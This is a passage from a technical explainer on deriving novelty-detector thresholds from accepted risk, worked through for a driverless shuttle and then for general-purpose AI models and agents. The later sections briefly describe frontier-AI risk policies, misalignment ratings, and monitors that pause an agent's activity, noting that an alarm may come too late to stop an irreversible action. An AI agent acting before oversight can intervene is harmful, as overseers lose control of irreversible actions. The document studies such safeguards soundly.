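The average error rate can meet the requirement at every step even when a small group suffers most of the errors. Suppose a detector misses 20% of wheelchair users but 0.2% of other pedestrians, because the calibration and training data contained few wheelchair users. If one pedestrian in 50 uses a wheelchair, the overall miss rate for people is 0.6%, which is about the limit.

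False alarms can be just as uneven. Suppose a program assesses photographs of skin lesions and refers unfamiliar ones to a doctor, and that 2% of patients have dark skin. With a threshold that gives an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the program could refer 30% of these patients and 4.5% of everyone else. The mathematical guarantee would still hold because it covers only the average. Patients with dark skin would wait longer and benefit less from the program.

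A separate threshold for each group would equalise the false-alarm rates, but it can be dangerous. A group's scores may be high because the model has seen few such patients and makes more mistakes on them. Raising the threshold would then suppress justified alarms. Collecting more data on the group and retraining the model addresses the cause. In the meantime, the developer should report both error rates for each group, with the number of cases behind them. To show that the detector misses at most 1% of wheelchair users, engineers need to stage 299 encounters with wheelchair users without a miss, however many other pedestrians they have tested.

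### A reviewer's checks

| Check | What the safety case should contain | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the target | The document it comes from, the harm and the unit of exposure | No source, or a switch from hours to kilometres after testing |
| Definition of novelty | A rule that two people can apply to the same recording with the same result | "Novel" means whatever came from another dataset |
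| Risk chain | A value, a source and a range for every factor | An exact miss limit with no range, or encounter counts from summer only |
| Independence | Data on joint failures, or a limit that applies only where the model errs | Multiplied probabilities for two networks that share a camera |
| Calibration data | Held-out trips from many days, with their number | Training data, or neighbouring frames counted as independent |
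| Misses | An upper bound for each kind of novelty and an allowance for unlisted kinds | One average, or tests only on kinds used for tuning |
| Alarm to stop | Closed-loop results, including late alarms and failed stops | Detection rates from recordings only |
| Groups of people | Both error rates for each group, with sample sizes | Overall rates only |
| Threshold | A calculation that starts from the accepted risk | A justification based only on AUROC or the 95% convention |

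To check the row on misses, the reviewer can withhold some kinds of novelty from the developers and run the test independently. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing on held-out families of anomalies, because developers can fit their detectors to any public test set.

The 95% convention can be mistaken for calibration. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sets each detector's threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from 50 ordinary runs in simulation, or from 10 on a real robot. Ten runs are too few to guarantee that false alarms occur in at most 5% of runs, because the counting rule requires at least 19. The procedure also includes no justification for accepting 5%.

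A reviewer with little time should start at the bottom of the table and ask for the threshold calculation. A developer who derived the threshold from an accepted risk can write the steps on one page. The reviewer can then change the encounter rate by a factor of three and see whether the shuttle still passes.

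## Keeping the threshold valid after deployment

A reviewer approves the threshold using evidence about one detector, one set of streets and one period of driving, all of which change once the shuttle is in service. Four kinds of change can make an approved threshold wrong, and each requires the developer to redo a different part of the derivation.

### What can change, and what to redo

| Change | Sign in the records | What to redo |
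|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs drift, for example in winter light | False stops become more or less frequent, and typical scores move | Calibration on recent trips, then the miss rate at the new threshold |
| New kinds of novelty appear, such as delivery robots | Reviewers find objects that match no entry on the hazard list | Hazard list, encounter rate and miss rate |
| Engineers update the model or replace the camera | An entry in the maintenance record, often with a jump in scores | Calibration, miss tests, closed-loop tests and the probability of a wrong action |
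| The accepted risk or the size of the fleet changes | Nothing in the detector's logs | Risk budgets, both limits and the plan for simultaneous stops |

A rise in false alarms is easy to notice. Ten shuttles together drive about 110 hours a day, so at the limit of 0.1 false stops an hour they make about 11 a day. If winter light raised the rate to almost 1 an hour, they would make about 100 a day.

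A rise in misses is much harder to notice. The same ten shuttles have about 400 novel encounters a year and miss four of them at the 1% limit. If the miss rate doubled, they would miss eight a year on average, but even at the old rate they have a 5% chance of missing eight or more. Reviewers would also have to find every miss without an alarm to guide them.

Scores can also drift downwards. A lens that slowly gets dirty could blur every frame and lower the scores of both ordinary and novel frames. False stops would become rarer, so nobody would complain, but the detector would miss more novel frames. The developer should therefore track the typical scores of ordinary frames as well as the number of alarms.

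Updating the detector's network can change the scale of its scores, which makes the old threshold invalid. Engineers can set a new threshold before release by running the updated detector on stored trips it was not trained on. This does not work with a new camera, because the stored trips no longer resemble what the detector will see.

Lowering the accepted risk tightens the limits on both missed detections and needless stops. If the regulator made the target five times stricter, the shuttle could miss only 0.2% of novel encounters and stop needlessly only once in 50 hours. Moving the threshold can't meet both limits, so the shuttle would probably need a better detector. A larger fleet does not affect a target per hour, but under a yearly cap on deaths, expanding the fleet from 150 shuttles to 1,500 would cut the permitted death rate per hour to a tenth.

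### A threshold that moves with human labels

The risk of setting a bad threshold accumulates with each recalibration. A developer who recalibrates every month with 95% confidence could have a 46% chance of exceeding the false-alarm limit at least once in a year. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) avoids this problem for misses by using a bound that holds at all times simultaneously. The method adjusts the threshold after every input to keep the share of novel inputs accepted below a limit α. The paper calls this share the false positive rate, but it is a miss rate in the terms used for the shuttle.

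The method is meant for settings such as the diagnosis of brain scans, where an expert examines every scan that the detector flags. The paper gives familiar inputs high scores. With that direction reversed, the method works as follows:

1. Start with a threshold so low that every input raises an alarm.
2. Score each new input. If it raises an alarm, an expert labels it. If it does not, the model answers, but with probability *p* an expert labels the input as well.
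3. Estimate the miss rate at every candidate threshold from the novel inputs that experts have identified so far. A novel input from the sample of accepted ones counts 1 ÷ *p* times, because it also represents those that nobody checked.
4. Add a margin ψ for the uncertainty in this estimate.
5. Choose the highest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is at most α. If there is none, continue to label everything.

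Suppose experts check a 20% sample of accepted inputs and find 2 novel ones, in addition to 190 among the flagged inputs. The 2 in the sample represent about 10 among all accepted inputs, so the estimated miss rate is 10 ÷ (190 + 10), or 5%, whereas without the sample it would be zero.

The margin is

ψ = √( (3*c* ÷ *N*) × [2 ln ln(3*cN* ÷ 2) + ln(2*L* ÷ δ)] )

*N* is the number of novel inputs that experts have identified, *L* is the number of candidate thresholds, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound ever fails. The double logarithm widens the bound so that it holds at every moment, but it grows very slowly. The factor *c* is 1 − β + β ÷ *p*², where β is the share of the *N* inputs that came from the sample. Checking fewer accepted inputs requires fewer labels but makes *c* larger. At a miss rate of 5%, checking 5% of accepted inputs instead of 20% would require about 1.6 times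 as many novel inputs for the same margin.

Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that once experts have identified enough novel inputs, the miss rate stays at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. Their proof assumes that the distributions of ordinary and novel inputs stay the same. The miss rate at a given threshold would change if the kinds of novel inputs changed, but not if the ordinary inputs changed or novel inputs became more or less common.

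### What the labels cost

In simulations with 100,000 inputs, Vishwakarma and colleagues set α to 5%, δ to 20% and *p* to 20%. They drew the scores from two bell curves whose centres were 2.9 standard deviations apart. A fixed threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs would miss 11% of the novel ones. The adaptive method kept the miss rate below the 5% limit, except when the researchers left out the margin. It also met the limit when the ordinary inputs were CIFAR-10 photographs and the novel ones were images from other collections.

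The number of inputs needed depended on how common novelty was:

| Share of inputs that are novel | Inputs labelled before the first usable threshold | Inputs before the miss rate came within 2 percentage points of the best permitted one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 9,004 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 26,435 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 39,864 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 70,559 |

In every row, experts had seen about 350 novel inputs by the time the first threshold became usable. The rest of their work was labelling ordinary inputs while they waited for novel ones.

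These figures are too optimistic for anyone who wants the guarantee, because the experiments used a smaller margin than the proven one. The researchers chose its constants by simulating coin tosses. With the proven margin, the same δ and 1,000 candidate thresholds, experts would need to see about 16,600 novel inputs, nearly 50 times as many, before any threshold was usable.

Experts also continue labelling after the threshold settles. At the best threshold for the simulated scores, with a fifth of inputs novel, they label 42% of inputs, made up of the 28% that the detector flags and another 14% that they check as part of the sample. The saving could be worthwhile for a hospital that would otherwise have an expert read everything.

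The researchers also changed the novel inputs halfway through so that their scores moved a quarter of a standard deviation closer to those of ordinary inputs. At the threshold that was best before the change, this raises the miss rate from 5% to about 8%. The method was slow to react when it used all past labels, because most of them came from novel inputs seen before the change. It reacted faster when it used only the most recent 5,000 or 10,000 novel inputs, but a short window keeps the margin wide, which causes more false alarms.

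The method declares a change when the estimated miss rate minus the margin exceeds α. A cautious operator can then discard the old labels and have experts label everything again. In the paper's tests of this option, a window of 10,000 was a better compromise than one of 5,000. The method offers no guarantee for the period before it detects the change, when new kinds of novelty are most dangerous.

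### Retraining the score as well

A threshold can't separate inputs that the score does not separate, so Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, also use the labels to retrain the score. They train a small network to tell ordinary inputs from the novel ones that experts have found, at first doing so after every 100 new finds. The system adopts the new score only if it accepts clearly more ordinary inputs, and then sets the threshold much as before.

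In CIFAR-10 tests with a 5% limit on misses, retraining a common confidence-based score eventually increased the share of accepted ordinary inputs by over 40%. But when the novel inputs changed from street-view-like scenes and other places to everyday objects from CIFAR-100, the miss rate rose further above the limit than it did with a fixed score, because the retrained score had become specialised to the old kind of novelty. The miss rate then fell back below the limit.

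Yamada and colleagues state that their proof covers a different version of the method from the one in their experiments. In the proven version, the threshold depends only on inputs collected after the current score was trained, whereas the experiments reuse older inputs and add a tuned margin. Both versions assume that experts label correctly. If the expert in the earlier example had mistaken one of the two sampled novel inputs for an ordinary one, the estimated miss rate would have fallen from 5% to 2.6%, and the threshold could have become too loose.

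Neither method suits the shuttle, which has to react before any expert could answer. The shuttle would also begin with an alarm on every frame, so it could not drive until a threshold became usable. With a 1% limit, that would take about 9,500 novel encounters, even with the smaller margin from the 2024 experiments. Ten shuttles with a combined 400 encounters a year would need about 24 years. The developer can still use human labels to check the assumptions behind the limits.

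### Updating the encounter rate from alarm logs

The developer assumed one novel encounter per 100 hours. Suppose reviewers label every alarm from the first 100 hours of service and find ten true ones. If the assumption were right and encounters were independent, the chance of ten or more would be about 1 in 9 million. The best estimate is now one encounter per 10 hours, so the maximum allowed miss rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

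A detector that misses 1% of encounters would now cause 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the accepted risk for the whole vehicle. To show that a detector meets the new limit, engineers would need 2,995 representative encounters without a miss instead of 299. Ten encounters in one day might all come from a single carnival, so the developer should collect data from more days before revising the estimate permanently. Until then, the operator should slow the shuttles or avoid the busiest streets.

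Combining old and new records can hide such a change. If reviewers counted 10 encounters in 1,000 hours before launch and 100 in the first 1,000 hours of service, the combined rate is 0.055 encounters an hour. That gives a limit of 0.18%, almost twice the limit based on the new rate alone.

Because alarm logs omit misses, a fall in true alarms could mean that novelty has become rarer or that the detector misses more of it. A high count of true alarms is therefore a good reason to tighten the limit, but reviewers need randomly selected footage to justify loosening it. If they watched a fifth of the driving by ten shuttles, or 8,000 hours a year, they would find about 80 encounters with novelty at the originally assumed rate. That is enough for a fair estimate of how often encounters happen, but the footage would contain fewer than one miss on average, so it could not confirm the miss rate.

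The logs can also improve the estimate of how often the shuttle would act dangerously without an alarm. For each true alarm, engineers can check what the perception model reported and whether the shuttle would have acted dangerously on it. If it would have done so in 30 of 100 cases instead of the assumed 10, the maximum miss rate falls to a third of its earlier value. This check again omits the encounters that the detector missed, where the perception model may do worse.

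### What manufacturers have to report

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles requires manufacturers to notify authorities without delay of critical occurrences. These are collisions that happen while the automated system is engaged and in which someone needs medical assistance, an airbag deploys or the damage exceeds a set level. Manufacturers have one month to report other serious problems that they need to remedy, such as driving outside the operational design domain (ODD) or failing to reach a safe stop when necessary.

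A yearly report covers a longer list, including newly identified safety-relevant scenarios, and gives totals per hour of operation or per kilometre. The manufacturer has to show that the system's performance is consistent with the assessment made before launch. If it modifies the system because a new scenario poses an unreasonable risk, it has to report this within a month and describe any scenario it had not anticipated. A new kind of novelty on the shuttle's route could easily fall under this rule.

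The list does not include missed novelty or detector alarms, so a report could satisfy it without an estimate of the miss rate. Collision counts alone would reveal a faulty detector only after it had hurt people. Authorities may request supporting data, and the shuttle's approval authority should ask for the number of novel encounters, the hours of footage reviewers watched and the misses they found.

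The UN rules adopted in June 2026 also require manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) contains reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences but creates no new obligations. The reporting duties under UN Regulation No. 185 will apply only once the regulation enters into force.

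A proposed amendment to the guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to analyse every occurrence but not to carry out every corrective action they identify. This is sensible for a detector, since lowering the threshold after each miss would soon cause too many needless stops. But manufacturers would decide which misses matter, and an authority could check those decisions only if manufacturers recorded their reasons.

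### Approving changes in advance

A threshold that adjusts automatically is hard to approve, because the authority tests a system with one threshold and a month later the vehicles on the road use another. After a crash, investigators would need to know which threshold the vehicle was using. A labelling mistake could also change how every vehicle behaves before anyone notices.

A manufacturer can reply that error rates can also change under a fixed threshold, and that the authority can approve a range and an update rule instead of a single number. If the highest threshold in the range meets the miss limit and the lowest meets the false-alarm limit, every threshold in between meets both under the tested conditions. The update rule would specify which data may move the threshold, how many trips or labels a change requires, and how often the threshold may change. The vehicle would log every change.

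Letting the manufacturer adjust the threshold within a range the authority has tested works well for ordinary drift that the tests covered, such as the change of seasons. It works less well for new kinds of novelty, because the authority tested the range only on known kinds. The detector must also be good enough for more than one threshold to meet both limits, or the manufacturer has no room to adjust.

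Under a 2022 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, and changes that follow an authorised plan do not need a new application. For devices that use AI, FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan for a program that reads scans could let the threshold move between two stated values after each recalibration. A change outside those values would normally need a new review.

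The EU driving regulation's reporting rules include no equivalent plan for thresholds, but the regulation does define an identifier for software relevant to a vehicle's approval. A changing threshold would fit this system more easily if the identifier covered the update rule and the permitted range instead of the current value.

### Who may loosen the threshold

False stops cost money, which creates pressure to raise the threshold. A fleet of 1,500 shuttles at the limit makes 600,000 false stops a year. If each costs €5 in delays and staff time, the total is €3 million a year. Suppose a higher threshold would halve the false stops but double the miss rate from 1% to 2%. The operator would save €1.5 million a year. Misses would cause 0.06 more deaths a year and false stops would cause 0.03 fewer, a net increase of one death every 33 years.

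Raising the threshold would exceed the risk budget. A calculation that valued preventing a death at €3 million would still favour it, because the expected cost of the extra deaths is only about €90,000 a year. Managers would see the saving in every year's accounts but might never see the extra death, so they would not learn from experience that the decision was wrong. An operator who thinks the budget is too strict should publicly give its reasons and ask the authority to revise it, leaving the threshold unchanged until then. Uber's delay before emergency braking shows how a company can trade safety for fewer false alarms in its own software without needing any outsider's agreement.

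The person who can loosen the threshold should be responsible for safety, and their pay and promotion should not depend on the service's revenue. They should require evidence about how often the detector would miss out-of-distribution inputs at the proposed threshold, since a count of false stops does not measure this. Any value outside the approved range should go back to the authority.

Lowering the threshold can follow a simpler procedure because waiting is usually more dangerous. The staff on duty should be able to lower it within the approved range, or take shuttles out of service, without asking anyone. Where possible, they should try the lower threshold on a few shuttles first, because a sudden change across the fleet could stop hundreds of vehicles in traffic at once. Restoring the old threshold afterwards needs the same evidence as any other increase.

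## Applying the procedure to general-purpose AI models

The shuttle drives on known streets and does one job. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, answers questions on almost any subject. An agent built on such a model also takes actions, such as running code or sending messages. Neither the model nor the agent has a fixed operating domain, which makes it harder to find an accepted risk level, define what counts as novel and estimate the harm from failing to detect a novel input. Most of these difficulties are smaller when a developer confines the model to one service.

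### Stating a tolerable risk for frontier AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes limits on the risk from the most capable general-purpose models, which are feared to enable harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A risk threshold might set how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that criminals use it to cause a given amount of economic damage. Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which call for extra safeguards if a model can, for example, give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.

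The paper's main proposal is to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A regulator or company sets the highest tolerable risk, identifies how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and finds the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit.

Suppose a regulator tolerates an added probability of 1 in 10,000 a year that an attack succeeds, and that ten groups a year would use the model to attempt one. A model that only summarises textbooks raises each group's chance of success by 1 in a million, which adds 1 in 100,000 in total. A model that solves practical problems for the attackers raises each group's chance by 1 in 1,000, which adds about 1 in 100. The capability threshold lies between the two. The second model would need safeguards that cut the added risk a hundredfold, so a detector that blocked such requests could miss at most one group in 100.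 The calculation is the same as for the shuttle, with groups of attackers in place of novel encounters.

Koessler and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet estimate such numbers reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgement, which are unreliable for rare catastrophes and unforeseen causes. Companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence about attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or splitting a scenario into stages and asking different people to estimate each one.

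For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. They regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set the tolerable level of risk.

The terms of a threshold matter as much here as they did for the shuttle. A limit on harm within 12 months could leave out a weapon that takes several years to develop. A limit on added risk needs a baseline, and if every company assumes that its competitors will release dangerous models, each can claim that its own model adds little risk. Other industries have not agreed on a level of acceptable risk to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British authority accepts a yearly frequency of 10⁻⁶ in the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss authority uses 10⁻¹¹ for fixed installations and tunnels.

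### Risk acceptance in the EU Code and company policies

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers of the most capable models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate". They must also define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They must justify how they use these tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable after adding a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for safeguards that fail.

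The Code does not set the size of that margin or the level of acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose the level themselves but must do so in advance, so they cannot adjust it just before a release. A provider can therefore follow the Code without stating a numerical probability of harm.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared company policies as of November 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta defined their thresholds mainly by describing capabilities. xAI set numerical thresholds, under which its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on the MASK test. None of the thresholds in the comparison was a probability of harm.

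xAI's first number is in effect a miss rate, but the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied it to any threat scenario. A rate of 1 in 20 means 5 answers a year if the model receives 100 dangerous questions and 5,000 if it receives 100,000. Without the number of questions and the harm that an answer can do, nobody can say whether 1 in 20 is strict or lax.

Some of these policies have since changed. Anthropic has replaced the version in the comparison, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI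 risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases and a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main conclusions in words. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended, as "low", and calls severe and pervasive unknown misalignment "very unlikely". According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, which evaluates AI models, questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Such words can rank risks, but a developer needs a number for "very unlikely" to calculate a maximum miss rate from it.

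Lawmakers have been more precise about severity. California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk by criteria such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. UA.News' *Anthropic proposes blocking AI models if more than 50 people risk dying* describes a draft federal bill from Anthropic that uses similar figures and would let a court block a model if the risk is foreseeable and imminent. A risk threshold would also need a maximum acceptable probability for such an event.

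### What counts as novel to a language model

Three of the four definitions of novelty are hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Nobody outside the company that developed the model can compare an input with undisclosed training data. An input can't fall outside the operating domain of a model that has none, and a model that writes free text has no list of known classes. The fourth definition, which counts an input as novel if the model answers it wrongly, still works wherever somebody can judge the answer.

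Undisclosed training data also make published detection results hard to interpret. A tester who doesn't know what a language model was trained on cannot rule out the mistake in Balachandran's document study, where the test counted memos as novel although they were in the model's training data.

Darrin and colleagues tested translation systems and chatbots trained on domains narrow enough that one can tell which inputs are new to the system. Their tests included inputs in a closely related language, such as Afrikaans given to a system trained on Dutch, and changes of subject, such as medical or legal texts. Many detectors use a model's internal values, which companies often do not reveal, so Darrin and colleagues used only the model's output probabilities.

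A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. One version of the detector averages these probabilities over the whole output. It also computes this average for each input in a reference set of ordinary inputs, and the novelty score is the distance from the new average to the closest one in the set. The method needs examples of ordinary inputs but not the full training data. A company that builds a service on somebody else's model could therefore use questions from its own service as the reference set, provided the model's supplier reveals the probabilities.

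A developer can instead target errors directly by having the model decline to answer when it is too uncertain. One way to measure uncertainty is to ask the model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. The developer can then choose a threshold using questions with known answers. This catches guesses, which tend to vary, but not a mistake that the model repeats every time. Darrin and colleagues found that a novelty detector can discard texts that the system handles well, which is a reason to measure errors whichever score a developer uses.

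### The harm from a miss and the fallback

The harm from a miss depends on how the model is being used. For example, a wrong answer about a medicine can be harmless in a quiz but kill a patient in a hospital. A general assistant has thousands of uses, and their proportions change from month to month. A single average across uses would hide the dangerous ones, just as the shuttle's overall miss rate could hide missed people among missed debris. The developer would therefore need a separate risk chain at least for each use that can cause serious harm.

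For an agent, the task is a better unit for measuring risk than the single input. If each action had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful mistake, a task of 200 actions would have about a 2% chance of at least one. But actions within a task depend on each other, so the developer has to measure the rate over whole tasks rather than calculate it from single actions.

A chatbot often has an easier fallback than the shuttle, because it can decline to answer, ask for a missing detail or hand over to a person. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should be transparent about what they do and do not know under OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour, which it updated in October 2026. The company said that current models do not yet fully reflect the update. Declining is not always safe, since somebody who asks about an overdose needs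 help at once.

Pausing an agent can prevent the harm from an irreversible action only if the alarm comes before the action. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This response could come too late to stop an agent from sending a payment.

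### A worked example: questions about medicines

A health service wants a language model to answer adults' written questions about 200 common medicines, a job that pharmacists do now. A detector refers novel questions to a pharmacist. A question is novel if it involves a medicine, patient group or combination of medicines that the service's approved set of test questions does not cover. Pharmacists can apply this definition without knowing what was in the model's training data.

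All the figures are invented. The accepted risk follows the rule that a new service should be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepted risk, equal to that of pharmacists' answers | 1 serious harm per million questions |
| Share allotted to missed novelty | One tenth, or 10⁻⁷ per question |
| Novel questions | 1 in 50 |
| Dangerous answer after a miss | 1 in 20 |
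| Serious harm after a dangerous answer | 1 in 500 |

Without a detector, novel questions would cause 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ serious harms per question, twice the accepted risk from all causes. The detector may miss at most 5% of novel questions. With a million questions a year, it could miss 1,000 novel ones. On average, 50 of these would lead to dangerous answers each year, which would cause one serious harm every ten years.

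The pharmacists' time limits how many false alarms the detector can raise. If they can answer 120,000 questions a year and the detector correctly refers 19,000, they have time for about 100,000 needless referrals, or 10% of ordinary questions. Needless referrals could also hurt patients by delaying answers. But if one in 10 million caused serious harm, the risk from delay, averaged over the year's million questions, would be only about 10⁻⁸ per question, a tenth of the share for missed novelty.

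These limits are much easier to meet than the shuttle's. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would need an AUROC of about 0.98, compared with 0.9999994 for the shuttle. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would still fail, because it would miss 15% of novel questions at the false-alarm limit.

The tests are also shorter. A calibration set of 1,000 ordinary questions from different patients is enough to guarantee the false-alarm limit with 95% confidence, if the threshold is set slightly higher. To support the 5% limit on misses, the detector has to catch 59 out of 59 novel questions. Pharmacists would find about that many by reading 3,000 randomly chosen questions, which they could do during a trial in which they still answer every patient themselves. Because these are real questions, the sample can include kinds of novelty that nobody had listed.

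The derivation needs several assumptions that the shuttle's did not:

- The supplier keeps the model unchanged, or announces every update so that the health service can recalibrate and test again.
- Patients mention the facts that make a question novel. Somebody who doesn't say that she is pregnant appears to ask an ordinary question.
- Patients wait for the pharmacist after a referral and don't take the question to another chatbot.
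- Doctors can estimate how often patients act on a dangerous answer and come to harm, for which there may be no equivalent of crash records.
- No single mistake dominates. A model may give thousands of patients the same wrong answer after a news report prompts them all to ask the same question, so many misses can come from one cause.

### Whether rough numbers are better than none

The case against setting thresholds this way is that they can be almost arbitrary. If all three factors in the medicines example were three times their estimates, the maximum miss rate would fall from 5% to 0.2%. If all three were a third of their estimates, the service would need no detector to stay within the budget. For attacks with biological weapons, the factors could be wrong by far more. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company can exploit this uncertainty to get the result it wants, and that the calculation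 makes the result look more credible than it is.

However, every release already accepts some level of risk, whether or not anyone writes it down. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon. Choosing a detector's threshold also means accepting some risk. If the health service used the detector with an AUROC of 0.95 at the conventional 5% false-alarm rate, the detector would miss 25% of novel questions. On the figures above, the service would then be accepting 5 × 10⁻⁷ serious harms per question, five times the budget. An explicit estimate lets a reviewer see that figure and dispute the factors behind it. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

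The sooner an estimate can be corrected from experience, the more it should determine the threshold. In a trial with 20,000 medicine questions, pharmacists would see about 400 novel questions and 20 dangerous answers to them. That would narrow the chance of a dangerous answer to a novel question to between about 3% and 8%, and the health service could adjust the threshold before patients relied on the model. A rough first estimate is therefore enough to start with.

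Estimates of rare catastrophes take much longer to correct from experience. If a company estimated the yearly probability of an attack at 1 in 10,000 and the true probability were 1 in 100, it would still have a 90% chance of seeing no attack in ten years. An explicit estimate is still useful for comparing safeguards and finding where experts disagree, but a detector's threshold should not depend on it alone. The recommendation that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them is right for such harms but too cautious for a medicines service that can check its estimates within months.
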